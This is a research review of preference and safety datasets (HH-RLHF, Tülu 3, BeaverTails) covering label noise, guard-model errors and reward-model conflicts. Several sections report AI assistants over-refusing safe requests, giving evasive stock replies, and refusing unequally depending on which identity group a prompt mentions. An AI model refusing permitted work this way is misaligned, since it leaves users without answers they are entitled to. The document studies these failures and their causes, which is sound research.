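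The size of the score gap matters because noise hides differences in severity. With 20% of labels flipped, a unanimous preference appears as 80% in the data, so no gap can exceed 1.39. A much worse reply that 99% of people would reject in favour of the refusal should score 2.4 points lower than the lock-picking tip, but with the noise it scores only 0.3 points lower.

Each pair of responses in HH-RLHF has a label from just one worker, so errors can cancel out only across similar pairs. That should work for common requests, such as questions about theft. An unusual request may have only a handful of similar pairs, so a few errors could determine what the reward model learns about it.

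### What 63% agreement means

Bai and colleagues described the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers as poor. The two groups made the same choice about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each group was right about 75% of the time. Either way, the workers' error rate is at least as high as in the example above.

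Both calculations assume that every pair has a right answer, which is doubtful. If people's preferences split 75 to 25 on a typical pair, two people would agree on about 63% of pairs even if neither made a mistake. The agreement figure alone therefore can't show whether the workers were careless or the question was contested.

The reward models agreed with the workers on 67–74% of held-out comparisons, depending on the batch, which is more often than the researchers did (63%). If the researchers had always been right and the workers' mistakes had been purely random, no model could have predicted the workers' choices on the same pairs more than 63% of the time. So, unless the researchers happened to check harder pairs, either they made mistakes too or the workers shared some habit that the researchers lacked. A reward model would learn such a habit as if it were a preference. An outsider can't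 tell which explanation is right, because the public files contain neither several people's choices on the same pair nor a worker ID for each choice.

### Systematic error

A habit that workers share can reverse a preference, which random error can't do. Suppose 60% of workers think a refusal is better than a confident, detailed answer, but 30% of the time those workers pick the detailed answer anyway because it looks like more work went into it. Nobody makes the opposite mistake. The refusal then wins only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons. It should score 0.41 higher than the detailed answer, but the reward model learns to score it 0.32 lower, and more labels of the same kind only make the wrong result look more certain.

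*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for unstable judgements in two newer datasets but did not study HH-RLHF. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was.

Some people in PRISM scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's standard greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which repeated scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no real opinion but had to enter a number. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what caught their attention. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a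 good role model can seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.

Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore alarms, but gave a score of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

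It is less clear how common such instability is. The paper's main text reports that about 20% of similar pairs in PRISM are inconsistent, while an appendix that uses a much larger pool of pairs reports 55%.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that these swings were systematic, whereas random swings would mostly shrink the gaps between scores. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

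That percentage may be too high. In the simulation described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from consistent raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from inconsistent raters changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure probably combines them. Li and colleagues also chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about, and verdicts on these change more easily than on ordinary requests.

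The definition of "inconsistent" is a bigger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. But PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that range from benign to harmful. A careful rater might look inconsistent for giving a low score to a question about supporting a friend who self-harms and a high score to a request for methods. Someone who gives a high score to anything that mentions self-harm would look very consistent. Keeping the second person and filtering out the first would make the labels stricter and could teach a model to over-refuse. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

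None of these percentages carries over directly to HH-RLHF, because its workers compared two answers instead of rating one on a long scale. A comparison is unaffected if a worker scores more generously at some times than at others. A developer collecting new data can cheaply test whether labels are stable by showing workers some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project.

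Repeated items would not catch every problem. If one worker always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both would pass a consistency check even though they are judging different qualities.

### Accurate answers to a different question

The red-teaming part of HH-RLHF has this problem on a large scale, because workers judged which reply was *more* harmful, while users of the dataset often want to know which replies are harmless. To measure the difference, Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then applied them to a random 10% of the chosen replies (about 4,200). The example replies to the lock question are invented.

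| Category | Share | What the chosen reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | "I won't help you get into someone else's home." |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense | "Which lock is the lock?" |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion, but less harmfully than the alternative | "Try the back window." |

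With a sample this large, chance alone would shift these shares by only about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers' judgement is a larger source of uncertainty. They gave each conversation one label, so no second person checked most of the sample for mistakes or differences in standards.

Their rules may also make the dataset look somewhat worse than it is. They accepted each worker's idea of what was harmful, so they could not count a cheerful answer to the question about alphabet soup as acceptable, even though there was no reason to refuse to answer.

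The audit does not measure the workers' error rate, because it graded one reply rather than the choice between two. Even if Anthropic had hired three more people to check every choice, the harmful replies would still be in the "chosen" column.

An estimate from an automated tool shows how easily the two problems get mixed up. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used a tool called Docta to look for wrong labels in 11 harmlessness datasets, and found an average error rate of 6.16%. Seven of the 11 are really different labels, such as "insult" and "threat", on a single collection of online comments. The rates for the other four vary widely:

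| Dataset | Labels that Docta marked as wrong |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 15.11% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts | 12.36% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| Online comments, average of seven labels | 4.1% |

Docta relies on the assumption that texts with similar meanings have the same true label. It uses differences between the labels of similar texts to estimate how many labels are wrong and to propose corrections. This is far cheaper than asking more people to label the texts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ten human judgements for every label in the comment collection cost about $2 million.

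Some of the corrections are clearly right. In BeaverTails, for example, the tool found an "unsafe" label on a reply saying there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books. But people had not fully verified the results, and the figure for HH-RLHF is especially hard to interpret.

HH-RLHF doesn't label any text "harmless", so Zhu and colleagues must have derived such labels from the pairs. One of the "errors" they list is a conversation, originally labelled "harmless", in which the assistant explains how to drug someone at a bar. The worker probably never thought it was harmless, only that the other reply was worse. At least part of the 15% therefore comes from converting pairs into labels, not from the workers.

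The true share of harmful texts with a "harmless" label could also be much higher than 15%. The manual audit found 43.7%, and when wrong labels are that common, a text's neighbours are a poor guide to its true label. If the analysis included both texts in a pair, however, that could have pushed the estimate up. The two texts differ only in the last reply, so they are close neighbours with opposite labels, and a correctly labelled pair could look like an error.

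### Would a definition of harm have helped?

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret "harmless" for themselves, because they wanted to test training methods rather than prescribe a definition. They also hoped that many people's intuitions would make the data more diverse. Chehbouni and colleagues blame the missing definition for the dataset's mix of silly and serious prompts. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI argued that imprecise instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgement, which leads to inconsistent labels.

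The hope for diversity was partly justified. The audit found prompts on subjects from privacy to drugs, some of which a fixed list of harms might have left out. But letting writers choose their own topics also produced prompts with no apparent connection to harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. And since a few dozen people wrote most of the data, the topics are probably more diverse than the writers' intuitions about harm.

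Anthropic could have given workers a written standard for judging replies without losing the diversity of attacks. The workers both thought of attacks and judged the replies, and only the first task benefits from free interpretation. A worker can invent an unusual way to ask about burglary and then apply the standard to the answers.

A written standard might have made the judgements more consistent. The 63% agreement fits that idea, but nobody seems to have tested it by running the same task with and without detailed instructions. The closest evidence comes from other datasets. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three people applied MLCommons' safety policy to replies that models gave under nine kinds of attack. On average, all three agreed on 87.7% of the replies. *CourtGuard* also cites an agreement rate of about 82% for BeaverTails, whose annotators were also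 given defined harm categories.

These rates are much higher than 63%, but the tasks were easier. Deciding whether one reply breaks a rule is simpler than ranking two bad replies, and some of the nine sets contained almost all safe or almost all unsafe replies. Agreement also fell where the policy was hard to apply. For one attack that hides the request in indirect clues, the three annotators were unanimous on only 64% of replies. Markov and colleagues are probably right that clear instructions help, but how much they would help with a task like Anthropic's is unknown.

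A definition of harm would also have made some of HH-RLHF's labels more consistent. It would have done little about the 43.7% of chosen replies that are harmful, because a worker shown two replies that both give burglary tips has to choose one under any definition. In BeaverTails, which does define categories of harm, about 45% of preferred answers are still harmful. To fix this, workers need a way to record that neither reply is acceptable. Chehbouni and colleagues list the lack of a real choice as a separate fault, and it probably affects more of the dataset than the missing definition does.

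### Labels from guard models

The demonstrations in Tülu 3 have no safety labels, and 939,344 examples are too many to label by hand. Djuhera and colleagues ran Llama Guard 2 on the mixture, and it labelled 97% of the examples safe.

The other 3% would be about 28,000 examples, but this is not a count of unsafe answers. Guard models make mistakes, and when the base rate (here, the share of examples that are really unsafe) is low, most of the alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of the examples are unsafe, the guard model catches 80% of those, and it wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones:

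| | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 9,400 | 7,500 |
| Safe | 930,000 | 18,600 |
| Total | 939,400 | 26,100 |

The model would then label about 97% of the mixture safe, as Llama Guard 2 did, but only 29% of the examples it flagged would be unsafe. It would also miss 1,900 unsafe examples.

The rate of false alarms can be well above 2% on difficult text. Suleymanov and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, the next model in the series, and it flagged 231 of the 968 replies that the benchmarks labelled safe, or 24%. Those benchmarks include many cases designed to confuse a classifier, so the rate should be far lower on the mathematics problems that make up a third of Tülu.

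The mistakes are also likely to be systematic. A guard model usually gives the same text the same label each time, so it repeats its errors on similar texts. Its harm taxonomy can also cause systematic errors. The instructions that Suleymanov and colleagues used for Llama Guard 4 bar models from giving professional medical, legal or financial advice. Under a strict reading of that rule, a sensible answer about the dose of a common painkiller is unsafe. A developer who deleted everything such a model flagged might remove much of the medical advice in the mixture but very little dangerous text.

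Filtering for quality would not solve the problem either. Djuhera and colleagues also had a language model rate the quality of the prompts and answers, and these ratings barely correlated with the safety labels. A well-written answer to a harmful request would easily pass a quality filter.

### Errors or different policies?

When a guard model disagrees with a human label, either may be wrong, or the two may be based on different rules. Suleymanov and colleagues examined such disagreements using CourtGuard, a system in which language models debate whether a reply is safe. One model argues that the reply breaks a written policy, another defends it, and a third gives a verdict. The policies came from MLCommons and OpenAI.

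Three people reviewed each case in which the CourtGuard system disagreed with a benchmark's label, and they changed the label only if all three agreed with the system's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels in a sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% in one from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The audit did not include HH-RLHF or the OpenAI moderation set.

Some of the changed labels were ordinary mistakes. For example, BeaverTails had marked a factual description of foxglove as unsafe. The description included a warning that the plant can be toxic. But the researchers attribute many of the changes to differences in what the benchmarks were meant to label. ToxicChat can mark a conversation as toxic because of what the user wrote, even if the assistant refused or its reply is missing. CourtGuard judges the reply and treats an empty one as harmless, so the two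 can label the same conversation differently and each be correct under its own rules.

The new labels are also debatable. In one case, a user asked how to find "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart, and the assistant suggested contacting the police and the vehicle licensing office. The reviewers changed the benchmark's label for this reply from safe to unsafe, but many people would agree with the original label.

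The method can also miss errors and favour the system whose verdicts prompted the review. Reviewers never saw cases in which CourtGuard and the benchmark made the same mistake, and every change moved a label towards CourtGuard's verdict. The changes raised the average accuracy of CourtGuard's best version from 87% to 92%. But the competing guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 each gained four points, so most of the changes probably didn't just reflect CourtGuard's peculiarities.

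Policy differences matter for the OpenAI moderation set too, even though OpenAI's auditors checked annotators' work on the training data. OpenAI has broadened its definition of violence since 2022. A filter that follows the current definition will flag a newspaper report of a battle. If that report is labelled 0 for violence in the public file, the test will count the correct decision as a false alarm.

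## What does a model learn from HH-RLHF?

Bai and colleagues tested what each half of HH-RLHF teaches by training reward models on eleven mixtures of about 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse on held-out pairs of the other kind than random guessing, which would pick the chosen answer 50% of the time.

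A model scores below chance when it consistently ranks the wrong answer higher. The chosen answer usually does more of what the user asked in the helpfulness data and less in the red-teaming data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data learns to score full answers above vague ones, so it scores the lock-picking tip above the refusal for the question about the neighbour's lock, and it makes the same mistake on most similar pairs.

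No single rule about fullness can fit both halves. Let $e(y)$ stand for how fully an answer $y$ does what the prompt asks, and imagine a reward model that can learn only one weight, $w$:

$$r(y) = w \, e(y).$$

Helpfulness pairs raise $w$ and red-teaming pairs lower it, so training on a mixture gives a value that fits neither. Fitting both requires a weight that depends on the prompt, $r(x, y) = w(x)\, e(y)$, with $w(x)$ positive for ordinary requests and negative for harmful ones. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models did something similar, first classifying the conversation and then scoring the answer accordingly.

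Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the researchers gave the harmlessness loss ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

The two kinds of prompt are also easy to tell apart. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. This distance separated helpfulness prompts from red-teaming prompts with a score of about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the method used no red-teaming examples. Adding ten such examples raised the score to 0.94. Subject matter is probably part of the reason. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, while slurs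 and crime vocabulary are much more common in the red-teaming half. A model can therefore fit both halves fairly well by learning which words are typical of red-teaming conversations, without learning what makes a request harmful.

Datasets can sometimes be mixed without such a clash. When Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on both HH-RLHF and human comparisons of summaries, the models did as well on each dataset as models trained on it alone.

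### Newer reward models show the same clash

HH-RLHF is still widely used, and by October 2026 developers had trained more than 500 public reward models on it. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 more to study the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each of six language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, three times on the helpfulness half, three times on the red-teaming half and three times on both. The table shows how often these reward models preferred the better of two answers. The first two columns cover prompts from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, and the last covers ordinary instructions answered by a strong model and a weak one.

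| Training data | Unsafe prompt: prefers the refusal | Safe prompt: prefers the answer | Ordinary instruction: prefers the strong model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming half | 98.7% | 5.8% | 17.8% |
| Helpfulness half | 11.5% | 91.4% | 87.4% |
| Both halves | 86.1% | 63.9% | 88.4% |

The models trained on the red-teaming half look very safe in the first column, but the last column suggests that they didn't learn caution. They preferred the weak model's answer on 82% of the ordinary instructions, where caution is no reason to prefer it. This is probably because a large share of the chosen answers in this half are harmless only because the assistant failed to answer.

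The models trained on harmlessness data did beat those trained on helpfulness data on several tests in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one, by 74% to 23% in one case. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that these models favour whichever answer looks less helpful, which on these tests is the correct one.

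Training on both halves restored good judgement on ordinary instructions, but the models still preferred a refusal for 36% of the safe XSTest prompts. They preferred a refusal for 87% of offensive requests but only 42% of dangerous ones, compared with 99% and 96% for the models trained on red-teaming data alone. Dangerous requests can be harder to spot than offensive wording because they can look much like ordinary how-to questions.

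Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the clash inside the models. They identified the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. In the models trained on red-teaming data, switching these neurons off raised accuracy on safe XSTest prompts by 27 points and lowered it on unsafe ones by 27 points. The neurons seem to control how readily the models refuse.

About half of the neurons important for one aim, helpfulness or harmlessness, were also important for the other, compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers. The researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from models trained for one aim into models trained for both. On harmlessness tests, copying from the helpfulness model and copying from the harmlessness model usually changed the results in opposite directions, but there was almost no such pattern on helpfulness tests. All 54 models learned from HH-RLHF,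 so the experiment can't show whether the aims themselves conflict or only this dataset's version of them.

### How assistants became evasive

Early in Anthropic's project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their RLHF-trained assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, if a user expressed any displeasure, the assistant would recommend therapy or other professional help.

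Bai and colleagues tracked the reward model's scores during training. On red-teaming prompts, the assistant's answers reached the very top of the score range in the human comparison data, while on helpfulness prompts they stayed well within it. The researchers concluded that they had trained the assistant too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

The imbalance arose because harmlessness is much easier to satisfy than helpfulness. A flat refusal gets a high reward on almost any red-teaming prompt, but a helpful answer has to be different for every question.

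Bai and colleagues partly fixed the tendency to refuse too often by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. Their later assistants were very helpful and much less harmful than ones trained on helpfulness data alone, though some excessive refusals remained. Changing the mix of prompts can stop an assistant from refusing too often, but it can't teach the assistant how to refuse better.

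### Three models, three versions of the data

Chehbouni and colleagues ran the most direct public test of what HH-RLHF does to an assistant. They chose three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had not had extensive safety training. Any refusals would therefore come from HH-RLHF. They trained each model on three versions of the data:

- **Helpful only:** the 118,263 training pairs from the helpfulness half.
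- **Full:** all 160,800 training pairs.
- **Filtered:** the 154,076 pairs that remained after the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "older".

Training consisted of one pass of SFT on the chosen answers and two passes of DPO. Each model then wrote 25 answers of up to 50 tokens to each of XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I am a computer program".

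| Model | Training data | Refusals to unsafe prompts | Refusals to safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| | Full | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| | Filtered | 49.18% | 23.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 1.40% | 0.08% |
| | Full | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| | Filtered | 39.34% | 17.17% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.98% | 0.13% |
| | Full | 62.54% | 25.95% |
| | Filtered | 59.30% | 21.41% |

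The models trained on helpfulness data alone almost never refused. Those also trained on the red-teaming data refused about half of the unsafe prompts, but between a sixth and a third of the safe ones too. They refused unsafe prompts roughly two to three times as often as safe ones, so they learned to distinguish the two to some extent.

A second test measured toxic language. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of toxic sentences and had it continue each one 25 times. For GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% with helpful-only training to 16% with the full data. For the other two models, it fell from 65% to 44% and from 60% to 49%.

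### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

Chehbouni and colleagues then tested whether refusals depended on the group a prompt mentioned. They took 25 safe XSTest prompts about absurd forms of discrimination against a real group and inserted each of the 50 identity terms into every prompt. An invented example is "Why can't older people own umbrellas?"

| Term in the prompt | Safe prompts refused by GPT-2 large, full data |
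|---|---|
| African American | 92% |
| Hispanic | 88% |
| Young | 30% |
| Older | 20% |

All the prompts mention discrimination, so the 92% refusal rate doesn't mean that the model refused almost every question about African Americans. But the wording was otherwise the same for every group, so the differences between groups must come from the terms used for them.

The pattern roughly matches the training data. "Old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness half, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming half. Workers often provoked the assistant with racist questions, and the chosen answer was usually the less forthcoming one. A model could easily learn to avoid talking about a group instead of learning to avoid racism. People asking sincere questions about prejudice against their own group would then be among those most likely to get no answer.

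### How much of this holds up?

**Many of the refusals may reflect confusion.** When the researchers asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data replied that it didn't understand the question and needed it rephrased. This counted as a refusal because the reply included "I'm sorry". GPT-2 likewise replied with a request for more context when prompted about how to "liquidate" a group of people. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after helpful-only training.

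For safe prompts, the distinction makes little difference to the user, who gets no answer either way. It matters more for unsafe prompts, because a model that says it doesn't understand may not have recognized any danger. The 61% in the table therefore probably overstates how much GPT-2 learned about harm. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a finer measure, in which a language model rates each answer from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that shuts down even safe related requests). That scale can distinguish a partial answer from a lecture, but it would still need a separate label for confusion.

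The filter deleted 6,724 whole training pairs, not just the identity terms in them. That is only 4% of the full dataset, but it would be 16% of the much smaller red-teaming part if all the deleted pairs came from there. The filtered GPT-2's odds of refusing were about 40% lower for both safe and unsafe prompts, as they would be if the filter had simply weakened refusal training. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts after filtering. To isolate the effect of the identity terms, the researchers would have needed to compare the filter with deleting the same number of random pairs from each part.

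**Word counts may not explain the gaps between groups.** GPT-2 had already learned to associate some groups with hostile language from its pretraining text. HH-RLHF could have taught it to avoid hostile subjects, and those associations could have determined which groups it treated as hostile subjects. The filter would not have prevented this, since it searched for 50 mostly neutral terms and could miss prompts that contained slurs but none of those terms.

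The models are small and old. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests but improved models with 13 billion parameters or more. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. A large current model trained on HH-RLHF would probably refuse fewer safe prompts than GPT-2 did. But Anthropic also saw over-refusal in its own much larger assistants, so small size doesn't fully explain the problem.

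The main finding holds despite these objections. Adding the red-teaming half greatly increased refusals of safe prompts in all three models. The reward models of Tanwar and Atanasova showed the same tendency in a test that compares scores and doesn't depend on key phrases. The differences between groups are also too large to be due to sampling chance, at least for GPT-2. The claim that they come from how often each term appears in HH-RLHF is plausible but unproven.

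### A conflict of aims or a fault in the data?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness may come from low-quality data or oversimplified aims, though the literature often presents it as inevitable. Many researchers treat over-refusal as a necessary result of making models safe. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's study, and half of them mentioned the trade-off or a downside of alignment.

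The aims do sometimes conflict. A full answer to the lock question would help a friend who promised to water the plants, but it would help a burglar just as much. If the assistant can't tell the two apart, it has to disappoint the friend or risk helping the burglar. Bai and colleagues say that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness.

A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't explain why a model would refuse to answer a question about terminating a contract, because the refusal protects nobody. The same is true when a model avoids questions only because they mention African Americans. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) goes further and supports the view that harmlessness is a necessary part of being helpful.

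Recent experiments with other data and methods give mixed evidence. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO to train agents for safety, helpfulness or both. Across training runs, gains in one tended to come with losses in the other, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. The researchers leave open whether this trade-off comes from DPO, too little data or a fundamental conflict between safety and helpfulness.

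Other results suggest that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes partly from the training method, not only from the aims themselves, because changing the method can reduce it. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3 on BeaverTails, which has separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method achieved a better balance than the alternatives, some of which lost a lot of helpfulness for a small gain in harmlessness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained separate models for the two preferences and then combined them. The combined model refused fewer harmless factual questions than models trained with RLHF and had comparable harmlessness scores.

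### Constitutional AI: new answers and new labels

Anthropic's own response was to stop using human labels for harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness according to 16 written principles. The method has two stages:

1. **Revision.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt. The researchers then have it criticize the answer according to a principle and rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advises against it. A new model learns from the rewritten answers through SFT.
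2. **Comparison.** The new model writes two answers to each red-teaming prompt. Another model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. These choices, together with the human helpfulness comparisons, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests but always explain why. They used 42,496 red-teaming prompts written by people and 140,335 written by a language model. They reported that the new assistant was "virtually never evasive" and less harmful than the older assistants at the same level of helpfulness.

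This is good evidence that evasiveness came from the old data. The researchers attribute it mainly to the labels, because workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, but say that asking workers to pick the more harmful answer may also have contributed.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the labels alone, however. The researchers told the workers who judged the assistants to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers behind HH-RLHF had no such instruction, so the new test penalized the older assistants for evasiveness that their training data had rewarded. The new method also used more than four times as many harmlessness comparisons, and the answers came from a different model.

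In Constitutional AI, each further revision raised answers' harmlessness scores and lowered their helpfulness scores, so some sign of a trade-off remained. But the helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained only on human helpfulness comparisons, and such models tend to give lower scores even to justified refusals. The drop may therefore be a poor measure of what users lost.

The new assistants could also be over-trained. Some became too harsh or added stock reassurance to most of their answers to red-teaming prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Better labels had changed which reply earned an easy reward, but the assistant could still overuse that reply.

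### Rewarding the safest useful answer

A more controlled test comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One learned when to comply and when to refuse. The other learned to be as helpful as possible within a safety policy. For the second model, the reward was

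$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ is a safety score, both from 0 to 1. A good alternative or a clear explanation also counts as helpful. With invented scores, three answers to the lock question might earn these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate lock-picking tip | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
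| A refusal that suggests ringing the neighbour about a spare key | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A curt refusal earns more reward than the tip, but the assistant can triple its reward by offering an alternative. An HH-RLHF pair that contains only the tip and the curt refusal gives the assistant no incentive to offer an alternative.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new reward was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as the other model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, though they measured helpfulness only for answers they had judged safe, so the two models' averages cover slightly different sets of answers. Even so, a conflict between safety and helpfulness can't explain why a different reward would improve both.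 At least part of the usual trade-off must come from training models to choose between full compliance and refusal.

Some of the conflict remains even with this reward. In one test prompt, a user asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's older model o3 gave the full details for one wording of this request and refused another. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the numbers, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. That is a better answer for most users, but a licensed fireworks technician who needs the numbers for work would still have to find them elsewhere.

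## What do Tülu's safety data add to a model, and what weakens the effect?

The simplest way to find out what a dataset contributes is to train the same model with and without it. Lambert and colleagues did this at the SFT stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Without CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, its safety average fell by about 18 points, but most other scores barely moved:

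| Test | Full mixture | Without the safety sets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 12.4 |

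Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "orthogonal" to the rest of the mixture, meaning largely independent of it. When they removed the three safety sets, four of the eleven scores on tests of other skills rose, six fell and one stayed the same. No score moved by more than 1.9 points, and the average fell by 0.6. That drop may have little to do with safety, because the removal also made the mixture 12% smaller, and the researchers found that average performance rises with the amount of SFT data.

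The red-teaming half of HH-RLHF taught reward models to prefer worse answers even to ordinary instructions. Tülu's safety demonstrations show no sign of that.

### Why so much safety remains without the safety sets

Part of the remaining 74.7 comes from how the tests are scored. XSTest, one of the six tests, also gives credit for answering safe prompts, so a model that answered everything would still score about 56 on it if all 450 prompts counted equally.

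The pretrained model can't explain much of the rest. Two other 8-billion-parameter models from the same Llama 3 family, RLHFlow SFT V2 and MAmmoTH2, scored only 43.5 and 47.8 on the same six tests after finetuning on different data. The Tülu model probably learned caution from the rest of its training mixture, most likely from the answers by OpenAI's models, which would have declined some of the requests in WildChat and added warnings to others.

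*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a wider experiment that removed safety behaviour wherever it occurred, instead of removing whole datasets. A language model checked the assistant's answers in each conversation for refusals, warnings, moral or legal reasoning, and redirection to safer alternatives. The researchers kept only the examples it classified with high confidence as free of all these, then duplicated some at random to restore the original size. A Llama 3.1 model trained on the result scored 49.6 on a set of safety tests, compared with 88.2 for one trained on the full data. The tests come from Ai2's later Olmo 3 project, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the 74.7. But the drop of 39 points, compared with 18 in Ai2's experiment, suggests that much of Tülu's safety training lies outside the three safety sets.

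This broader removal lowered the average score for other skills from 67.4 to 59.5. Perhaps caution and ability are less separate than Ai2's experiment suggests. The filter may also have removed useful examples, since it dropped everything the classifier was unsure about and filled the gaps with duplicates. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### Why removing WildChat helps

Ai2 also removed the 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the safety average rose from 93.1 to 95.2. Less dilution of the safety data doesn't seem to fully explain this rise. Removing WildChat increased the safety sets' share of the mixture from 11.8% to 13.2%, while removing the mathematics data, about a third of the mixture, increased it to about 18% but raised the safety average only to 93.5.

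Something in WildChat itself therefore probably contributes to the gain, unless the gain is partly chance. WildChat's users sometimes made harmful requests, and GPT-4 may have complied with some of them. The dataset could then contain both the refusals that help explain the 74.7 and the harmful answers that keep the full mixture below 95.

Leaving WildChat out would improve the safety score, but Ai2 had good reason to keep it. Without it, the chat score fell from 12.4 to 7.5, and the average across all skills fell from 60.1 to 58.9.

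### Safety falls after SFT

The 93.1 describes a model that has finished only the first of Tülu 3's three training stages. Lambert and colleagues report the safety average after each one:

| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
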